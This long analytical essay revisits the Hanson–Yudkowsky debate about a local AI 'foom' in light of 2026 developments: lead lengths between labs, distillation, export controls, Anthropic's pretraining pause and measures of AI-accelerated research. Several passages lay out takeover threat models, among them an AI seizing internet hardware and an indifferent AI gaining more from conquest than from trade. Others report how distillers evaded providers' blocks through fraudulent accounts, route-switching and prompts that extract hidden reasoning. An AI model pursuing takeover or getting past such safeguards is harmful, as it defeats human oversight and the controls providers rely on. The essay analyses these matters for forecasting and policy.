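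| Yearly growth in training computing power | Yearly fall in the gap above the floor | Time to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 22% | 2.8 years |
| Twofold | 12% | 5.6 years |
| 30% | 5% | 15 years |
| None | None | Never |

Algorithmic progress would soften the slowdown, since it acts like extra growth in computing power. The table describes loss, and usefulness might keep rising faster than loss falls. Still, a developer whose computing power stopped growing would have to get all further progress from better methods and data. AI systems might help find those methods, in which case research effort could grow even if the supply of chips did not.

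This is a serious problem for the original foom scenario. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that spread to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes by taking over computers on the internet. By the formula above, that would be worth about six years of fourfold annual growth, provided that the AI also had enough new text and time to retrain itself. But his AI started as a small program in a basement. The developer of a leading model today already uses much more than one five-thousandth of the world's AI chips, so the model could not repeat that jump even if it seized all the others.

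## Does trade keep any one AI project from pulling away?

Hanson expected trade to keep AI projects close together, because no project makes most of what it uses. The developer of a leading model today buys its chips from one company and its electricity from another, and neither supplier could work without thousands more. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), an essay he quoted at length in the debate, Hanson argued that people who imagine the future tend to forget this. (Autarky is economic self-sufficiency.)

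He guessed that the habit is very old. Until a few centuries ago a small tribe could make nearly everything it needed, and our minds evolved in such tribes. People have since grown rich by specializing and trading, first across a town and then across the world. Yet futurists dreamed of space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth, and of refrigerator-sized factories that could make anything, including more factories. On the factories, Hanson argued that manufacturing took up about 15% of economic output and its machinery about 5%, and that precise control of atoms would by itself make only the machinery cheaper.

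Hanson saw a "local singularity", the essay's name for something very like foom, as another dream of this kind. A small group would have to keep advancing one technology without needing outside advances, and its own advances would have to be enough for it to take over the world. He knew of no technology that had met both conditions.

Chips are the best evidence for Hanson's view today. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train AI models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knows how to build, and much of the memory comes from South Korea. If a developer's AI invented a better chip, the developer would still need a manufacturer to make it, and that manufacturer would probably also work for the developer's rivals.

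Yudkowsky agreed that this kind of dependence ties a project to everyone else, but he thought technology could remove it. In "Total Nano Domination" he imagined sending a modern computer back to 1950. He doubted that even the Soviet Union could have used it to take over the world, because nobody there could have built another. He thought a nanofactory that could copy itself and came with a library of designs would be different, because its owner would need no suppliers.

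He didn't expect such self-sufficiency to appear suddenly. A machine might make 99% of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside, so rival countries could approach full self-replication together. But the closer they got, the more a tiny lead would matter. Suppose emulated researchers think ten thousand times as fast as people, and one country speeds up its researchers by 50% fifty minutes before anyone else does. In those fifty minutes, its researchers do nearly a year and a half of work while their rivals do about a year's worth, and they may use the extra work to find the next improvement.

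Hanson answered in "Whither Manufacturing?" that production doesn't always become more local as technology improves. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers. Personal computers made computing more local instead, but by 2008 that trend was already reversing, and the growth of AI has since moved much more computing into enormous data centers. Hanson also pointed out that an AI that depends on distant factories will find it hard to build an arsenal in secret. Yudkowsky thought a clever AI could invent cover stories and start with a few mail-order proteins, but Hanson replied that taking over the world might require more.

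### What makes a lead large or small

Hanson's most useful contribution here was a list. In "Friendliness Factors" he imagined several companies competing to make the next lawnmower or cell phone, and asked what determines how much better the best one will be. He came up with fifteen factors, of which these six seem to matter most for AI:

| Factor | Leader's margin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Information leaks** | Smaller | Rivals copy the best methods |
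| **Shared standards** | Smaller | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| **Interdependence** | Smaller | The winner's gains are also gains for its suppliers |
| **Cumulative advantage** | Larger | Winning one round helps a company win the next |
| **Lumpy design** | Larger | Quality depends on a few crucial choices |
| **Legal barriers** | Larger | Rules stop competitors from sharing information or parts |

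The number of competitors also matters. If three companies' scores are equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best will, on average, beat both the second best and the average company by 25 points. With nine companies, the lead over the second best shrinks to 10 points and the lead over the average company grows to 40. So in a field with many competitors, the top companies can be close together while many others are far behind.

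Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added some of his own. He cared most about cumulative advantage and what he called "recursivity", how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

Suppose the leading project gains one point a month on its rivals through its own efforts, while leaks let them close a fifth of the gap each month. The gap settles at five points, where the leader's monthly gain equals the fifth that its rivals close. Now suppose the leader's monthly gain is proportional to its lead. If it gains 10% of the gap while leaks close 20%, the gap shrinks. If it gains 30%, the gap grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months. Hanson's argument therefore doesn't require everything to leak, only that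 leaks close the gap faster than the lead compounds.

### Can AIs learn from one another?

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would exchange much, because each would have its own way of thinking. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time. Each forms a concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, but neither can use the other's ideas directly. In 2008, researchers could get standard datasets, but they hardly ever transferred what one program had learned to another, because it was easier to let each program learn everything again. Yudkowsky thought improvements to an AI's own code would be just as hard to trade, so most of the benefit would stay with the AI that made them.

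Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that nearly every new technology starts out in a wide variety of forms. Some early cars ran on steam, for example. Once people start using a technology seriously, they settle on whatever works best, and those who stick with odd designs fall behind. He expected groups with shared standards to pass improvements around and beat loners who started from scratch.

AI systems did converge. Nearly every leading language model is some kind of transformer, a design Google published, so a trick that helps one often helps the others. People also take methods with them when they change jobs, as when several who had worked on GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Some companies, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese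 AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Yudkowsky was largely right about how AI models work internally, since nobody can simply move a skill from one company's model into a differently built one. But developers don't need to transfer internal concepts, because the models have human language in common. A developer can train one model on answers written by another.

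### Distillation

Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation. In a typical case, described in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. They paid for each answer once and could reuse it as often as they liked. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, covers this case and many others that Reuters found by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

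Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop.

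The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarizes the agencies' accusations, which include fraudulent accounts, resellers that strip out identifying details, and software that switches routes when a provider blocks one. Some requests prompted a model to narrate the reasoning behind an earlier answer, to recover steps that its developer meant to keep private. The agencies added that the famous $5.6 million training cost of one DeepSeek model left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

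Such traffic is hard to spot. According to Just Security, Anthropic had disclosed in February that three of the companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not stand out from a busy customer's usage.

It is much less clear how much of Chinese AI's progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. We can't settle this from the number of exchanges, because we don't know how much worse the models would have been without distillation. To find out, someone would have to train the same model twice, with and without the borrowed answers.

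Distillation also doesn't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and a developer still needs advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely on it too much could come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. So it is better suited to keeping a rival close behind the leaders than to putting it ahead. Keeping rivals close is enough for Hanson's argument, and distillation did this even though the leaders were trying to stop it.

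### Secrecy and export controls

Rivals can't distill a model they can't access. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, and each month they hold a model back adds about a month to their lead over anyone who has to wait for its outputs. A developer loses sales by keeping its best model private, but it can recover some of that revenue by selling a weaker version.

Developers can also make the answers they can't hide less useful for distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the three agencies suggested that developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web points out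 that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

Governments now also limit some releases. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Brennan Center, 2026), though the ban lasted less than three weeks. Later that month, under government pressure, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at first only to government-vetted organizations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration has since drawn up an unpublished framework for such models. It calls the framework voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it is voluntary in name only.

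Controls on chips probably matter more. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department restricted this on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies must now identify their end users. Some senators also want to make the Netherlands and Japan limit their own companies' sales to Chinese chipmakers to match American rules.

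These controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although Chinese developers keep finding workarounds. This fits poorly with Hanson's expectation that interdependence would narrow leads. A supply chain that every developer needs keeps the leader dependent on others, but it also holds back any developer that loses access.

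China is building barriers too. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts access through websites and apps, as well as any technology that is already public. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were also discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits could eventually cut American developers off from the Chinese open models they build on.

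Most of these barriers are between countries, and several developers compete on each side. The barriers make it easier to imagine one country or alliance pulling ahead, but they do much less to separate one laboratory from others on the same side.

### Can the fear of a race start one?

Hanson warned about this sort of rivalry in "Total Tech Wars". Any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe its arrival as a war. If a large enough group believes that its opponents want total victory, it stops cooperating with them. The opponents notice, and the belief comes true. He added that governments have wasted a great deal of money on technological races they thought they had to win.

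A small game shows how this can happen. Two countries each choose to trade or to fight. If both trade, each gets 10. If only one fights, it gets 8 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, each gets 4. A country does better by trading if it thinks the chance that the other will fight is below one in three. Above that, it does better by fighting, so suspicion alone can start the conflict.

Yudkowsky thought the payoffs for AI were different. He suggested that an AI with a decisive lead and no concern for people might get 10 from trading but 1,000 from taking over the universe. If 1,000 replaces the 8 in the game above, fighting is the better choice however much each side trusts the other. He thought fear could be self-fulfilling only where sharing makes the difference between a close race and a takeover, as it probably does with nanotechnology. But he expected AI progress to jump so sharply,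 or be so hard to share, that somebody could take over even if everyone had been trading until then. Hanson said he would need a very good argument to treat AI so differently from every earlier technology.

Relations between the United States and China have partly borne out Hanson's warning. American limits on chips gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to distill American models, and distillation has become another source of friction. But the two countries are far from total war. They have agreed to keep people in control of nuclear-weapons decisions, and in September 2026 they set up a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents. These events don't test Yudkowsky's claim, because no AI has yet had the option of taking over.

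### If AI could do the outside world's work

Hanson's case rests partly on a leader's need for suppliers and partly on its inability to keep its methods to itself. The leader would need its suppliers less as AI learned to do their work. AI could take over software and chip design early, because they need little besides computing power. A plant that makes advanced chips is much harder to replace, because it takes years to build and uses special machines from several countries. Hanson also observed in 2008 that manufacturers often don't know how they achieve the quality they do, so an AI couldn't simply follow written instructions.

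A leader that could do the outside world's work itself would probably also leak less. If it no longer needed customers' money, it could stop selling access to its model, which would end distillation. If AI did most of its research, fewer employees would know enough to take its secrets to a rival. It could still lose its model to a thief, though.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether trade among AIs would include people. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Yudkowsky replied that this argument ignores the cost of dealing with each other. To an AI that thinks ten thousand times as fast as a person, an hour's conversation would seem to last more than a year, and the AI would still have to check the person's answer. He compared humanity to a country that can't adopt new technology or receive investment.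 Hanson, who was thinking mainly of brain emulations, expected them not to kill or rob people, because doing so would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations. If he was right, people would keep what they owned but might find it hard to earn anything more by working.

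## How large are the leads between AI developers, and do they last?

Leads between AI developers have ranged from a few weeks to a little over a year, and they are mostly shorter now than in 2020. Hanson guessed that the first project to emulate a brain would not be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. Language models are a different technology, but his guess has fit them well so far.

A lead is the time between one developer's best system and a rival's equally capable one, so its length depends on the test used to compare them. Recent models are usually compared on two indices from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, each combining many benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The Intelligence Index suits comparisons of new releases, because its tests change between versions.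 *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports Intelligence Index scores from October 2026.

| Leader | Released | Rival that matched it | Lead | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | June 2018 | BERT (Google), October 2018 | 4 months | GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs), August 2021 | 14 months | AI21's own comparison on language tasks |
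| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 12 months | MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Progress Index |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | Under a month | Intelligence Index |

GPT-3's lead was the longest, but publication dates may overstate it. DeepMind published Gopher, a clearly stronger model, in December 2021. Gopher's documentation dates the model to December 2020, seven months after GPT-3.

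The length of GPT-4's lead depends on how the models are tested. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. When each model first saw five sample questions with answers, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and Gemini Ultra 83.7%. When Google had both models reason through every question 32 times, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 87.3%. Anthropic's model, which came three months after Google's announcement, matched GPT-4 without a special method.

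First place began to change hands often in 2024. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, OpenAI held the top spot until Claude 3 Opus took it in March 2024. OpenAI regained it in April, lost it to Google in early August, won it back within weeks and lost it to Google again in November. These votes measure which answers people prefer, and the preferred model isn't always the most capable. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* nevertheless describes the three years after ChatGPT as "mostly-unchallenged leadership" for OpenAI. It reports a near-consensus among insiders around the start of 2026 that Anthropic had moved ahead where it mattered, then calls the contest between the two "too close to call".

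### The state of the race in late 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Google followed in October with Gemini 4 Argon. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) describes the three companies as taking turns at the top. On 23 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index with 58 points, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tied at 53.

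On the Progress Index, first place looks more stable. Raschka's dates imply that an Anthropic model was the best publicly available model on 9 June and 1 September, and he reports that another Anthropic model led on 3 December. Rivals may have gone ahead in between, but a company that keeps regaining first place can have a lasting advantage even if none of its models leads for long. Yudkowsky's worry about cumulative advantage concerned this kind of persistence.

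Companies that publish their models' weights are somewhat further behind. For each such model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

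These numbers are sensitive to small choices. Customers could already use Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's own service on 23 October, and counting from that day makes the lag 52 days. In October, it was three points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, but by early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models.

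Epoch AI, which combines benchmarks in its own index, finds that open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. They are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months. Earlier in the year, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

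A single release can sharply change the measured gap between open and closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the widest gap on record as 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses different benchmarks, puts the smallest gap at around the time of DeepSeek-R1, a month later. The two results are compatible because R1 was a reasoning model, V3 was not, and the closed companies had only just started selling reasoning models. But the next release will probably break any trend based on so few points.

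Hanson's picture of many close competitors fits only part of the industry. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models and a much more crowded field of open ones, which it describes as in "perpetual catch-up". Even among open models, only 23 of the 324 that *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks were better than every open model before them.

### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since the late 1970s. The problem compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. If the top row is *a, b* and the bottom row is *c, d*, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. For larger tables, both are sums of many products and differ only in the signs of those products.

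Those signs make shortcuts possible. A computer can find the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* table in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The new proofs show that nobody can do this for the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

The results are similar, but Anthropic's is stronger. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as an exponential of *(log n)^(4/3)*, and OpenAI proved the same with *(log n)^(5/4)*. A fixed power of *n* is an exponential of a constant times *log n*, so either bound is enough to rule out a method whose steps grow only as a fixed power of *n*. Both bounds are still far below the roughly *2ⁿ* steps of the best known method.

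Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic released their proofs of VP≠VNP about four hours apart, and that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The proofs also give different bounds, so OpenAI is unlikely to have simply copied Anthropic's paper. Both companies had systems able to solve a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than four decades, which is strong evidence that they were close in capability.

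That isn't evidence that the companies were only four hours apart, though. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks, or may have hurried to finish after seeing that Anthropic had succeeded. Both companies had also said on 26 October that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly computers must solve certain logic problems. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) notes that both had spoken to the journal *Science*, so they may have known about each other's plans. The companies have not matched each other on every problem. Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, and OpenAI had proved the local smoothing conjecture in October.

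### What the measures miss

Public rankings leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic, for example, used an internal research version of Claude for its VP ≠ VNP proof. If a company tests a model privately for two months before releasing it, and a rival releases an equally good model three months later, the real lead was five months, unless the rival also delayed its release. When companies wait about equally long, the delays roughly cancel. But a company that stopped releasing its best models could build a lead that outsiders couldn't measure.

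Benchmark scores can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, or accidentally on the test itself. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight whose questions are secret. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the secret ones. The secret benchmarks may measure different skills, but a nearly twofold difference is large enough to take seriously.

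Distillation may do something similar. A model that has learned to reproduce good answers to common questions can score well and still do badly on unfamiliar work. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that DeepSeek-R1 scored well but saw little valuable use. She Zongming defends the Chinese developers, pointing out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved even though Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. That counts against their depending entirely on distillation, but Moonshot could still have been using answers that it or others had collected earlier.

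None of these tests measures how much computing power a company has, which may be their most important omission. Only a few organizations could run a million copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though anyone can download it. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that companies' share of the computing power in large AI clusters rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States.

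Hanson measures an AI's power by its total capacity to get things done, so the number of copies matters as much as their quality. Suppose each copy of the leader's model can do 1.8 times as much as a copy of a follower's, and the leader can run ten times as many copies. If the work divides up easily, the leader can do 18 times as much. Most of that lead would come from chips, even though benchmarks would show it as a few months. Hanson's argument that leaks help followers catch up doesn't apply much here, because a follower that steals a model still needs the chips to run it. His argument about suppliers does apply, since chip companies can sell to everyone unless a government stops them.

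### How much is a three-month lead worth?

A lead of a few months sounds harmless when progress is slow. But suppose the leader's capability doubles every *D* months and a rival follows the same path *L* months later. The rival always has what the leader had *L* months ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

*2^(L/D)*

At the recent pace, the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. A three-month lead is then a factor of 1.8, so the leader's system might handle ten-hour tasks while its rival's handles tasks of five and a half hours. That is a commercial advantage, but it would hardly let the leader take over the world. If the doubling time were much shorter, a three-month lead would be a much larger advantage.

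| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a one-week lead | Advantage from a three-month lead | Lead needed to be ten times ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1.05 times | 1.8 times | 12 months |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 8 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 week | 2 times | about 8,000 times | 23 days |

The last two rows are awkward for Hanson, because he forecast that the world economy would double every week to every month. If emulation projects were a year apart, as he thought possible, and the leader could double every month, its advantage would reach a factor of 4,096. So even if he was right that no leader would be much more than a year ahead, a local takeoff is ruled out only if leads also get shorter as growth gets faster.

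Yudkowsky's example of a fifty-minute lead shows the same thing on a smaller scale. His emulated researchers would do nearly a year of work in that time. If their technology doubles in power with each year of work, then by the formula the leader's technology would be only about 1.9 times as powerful as its rival's. Yudkowsky was more worried about the further speed-ups the leader might find in those fifty minutes.

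He also described a longer lead, in which one country has working emulations a day before anyone else. After an hour, which would give the emulations about a year of thought, they might raise their speed from ten thousand to a hundred thousand times human speed, and an hour later to a million. But Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that the advantage would depend on the state of computers when emulations arrived. Yudkowsky wrote that if computers were still so slow that the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, being first would bring no special advantage, since a day's lead would give them only 14 minutes of thought. Hanson likewise expected a gradual transition if computers were the last obstacle. He granted that a group could gain enormous wealth if it suddenly made the final breakthrough when computers were already very cheap.

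The formula assumes that the lead in time stays fixed and that the follower can't copy faster than the leader invents, but both assumptions could be wrong. If leads shrink in proportion to the doubling time, the ratio stays the same. At today's ratio of 1.8, weekly doubling would mean a lead of about six days. There is some evidence that leads have shrunk. In the years up to 2025, task length doubled about every seven months, so the twelve months that Anthropic needed to match GPT-4 amounted to a factor of 3.3. Today's three-month lead amounts to a factor of 1.8, even though progress is faster.

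I would not expect that to continue automatically, because copying takes time too.

To copy a leader's AI, a rival has to collect its answers or work out the leader's methods, and then find the chips for a training run. If that takes at least a month however capable AI becomes, a leader whose AI doubles in capability every week would stay about twenty times ahead. But Hanson's competitors can stay close to each other at almost any pace of progress if AI speeds up copying as much as it speeds up invention.

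A local takeoff also requires the leader to surpass the rest of the world combined, not just one rival. If ten equal rivals were all three months behind and their capabilities added up, the leader would need to be more than ten times as capable as each of them. Its capabilities would have to double in less than about 27 days to open that gap. This would be even harder if the rivals were only a week or two behind, and the leader's nearest competitors in late 2026 seem to be much closer to it than the best open-weight model is.

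### Giving up part of a lead

A leader can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the main stage of training on text, by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage about the delay, where Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

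The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the delay matters much less than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods than it had in November.

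At the current doubling time, losing a full six weeks would leave a company's capability lower by a factor of 1.3, while losing three days would leave it about 2% lower. The two estimates don't quite conflict, because Amodei was comparing the delay with the gaps between companies and Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. A company can release its next model six weeks late even if its research is set back very little.

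Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that following this rule throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait is shorter than the pretraining delay, but it applies every time a better model could help build the next one.

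Short leads limit how much any company or country can slow down alone. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. He therefore wants an international agreement. If one project had been as far ahead as Yudkowsky feared, it could have paused for years without needing anyone else to agree.

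## How much is AI speeding up AI research today?

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates that Anthropic's AI capabilities are probably improving about twice as fast as they did a year or two ago, and that AI's help with the research is probably the main reason. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released their own figures, but these measure different things and are hard to compare.

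AI's effect on the pace of AI research is the most direct evidence available on the 2008 dispute, because we could only guess at what AI self-growth might look like from comparisons with apes and farmers. Hanson wrote in 2013 that growth economics should guide us "until we actually see substantial AI self-growth".

### Tasks, output and progress

People who say that AI is speeding up research may mean that it performs a large share of the tasks, that each researcher gets more done (often called "uplift"), or that AI itself is improving faster. AI can perform a large share of a company's research tasks while the company's AI improves hardly any faster than before.

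The reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show the limits of parallel computing. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*1/((1 − f) + f/s)*

If AI does half the work instantly, *f* is 0.5, *f/s* is zero, and the pace doubles. A better AI can't increase the pace further unless it also does some of the other half. The maximum speedup is 10 times when AI does 90% of the work and 100 times when it does 99%, so automating that extra 9% can multiply the pace by as much as automating the first 90%.

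The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but researchers do more of the tasks that have become faster. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. In that case, if code were useful only in fixed proportion to their other work, researchers could have used at most twice as much of it. So either they get real value from the extra code or they are writing a lot that they don't need.

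In Kwa's simplest model, a researcher's output is multiplied by the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of their time. With eight times as much code and half the time spent coding, that gives 8^0.5 = 2.83. Kwa noted that this might be too high, because AI may write longer code for the same job and probably helps less with the code that matters most. Adjusting for both lowers the figure to about two. His central guess was 2.5.

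Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to *(labor)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45*. If researchers got 2.83 times as much done with the same computing power, research would move only 1.77 times as fast. The same change can therefore be measured as eight times the code, nearly three times the output per researcher, or less than twice the progress.

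### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measurement is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. To estimate it, METR's staff time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, give the same tasks to AI models, and fit a curve that relates a task's length to a model's chance of success.

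In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

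The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal steps on METR's graph also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

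METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, and they did much worse. METR's staff found none of the AI tests they designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what is worth studying is a large part of research, and by Amdahl's law it will limit the pace of research for as long as people have to do it.

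### What happens inside OpenAI and Google

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved help from a person.

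A second report with the same main title followed on 18 November. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finish a task without any help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

How often coding agents succeed depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

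These rates imply a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours, compared with the 27 hours that METR found. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those Naam derived from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as those from Google's. He concludes that influential forecasts have greatly overestimated what AI can do in real work.

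He seems right about the level. Real tasks are messier than test tasks, and some of those that researchers hand over may be impossible. His claim that progress is also much slower than forecast is less certain. In OpenAI's figures, doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by about 10 points, and both success rates rose by 22 or 23 points between March and October. So at a given success rate, agents could handle tasks about four times as long after seven months, a doubling every three to four months, much like METR's trend. Naam calculates slower growth from the 80% success level between June and October. Neither calculation is precise, because OpenAI uses software to judge which tasks succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have taken.

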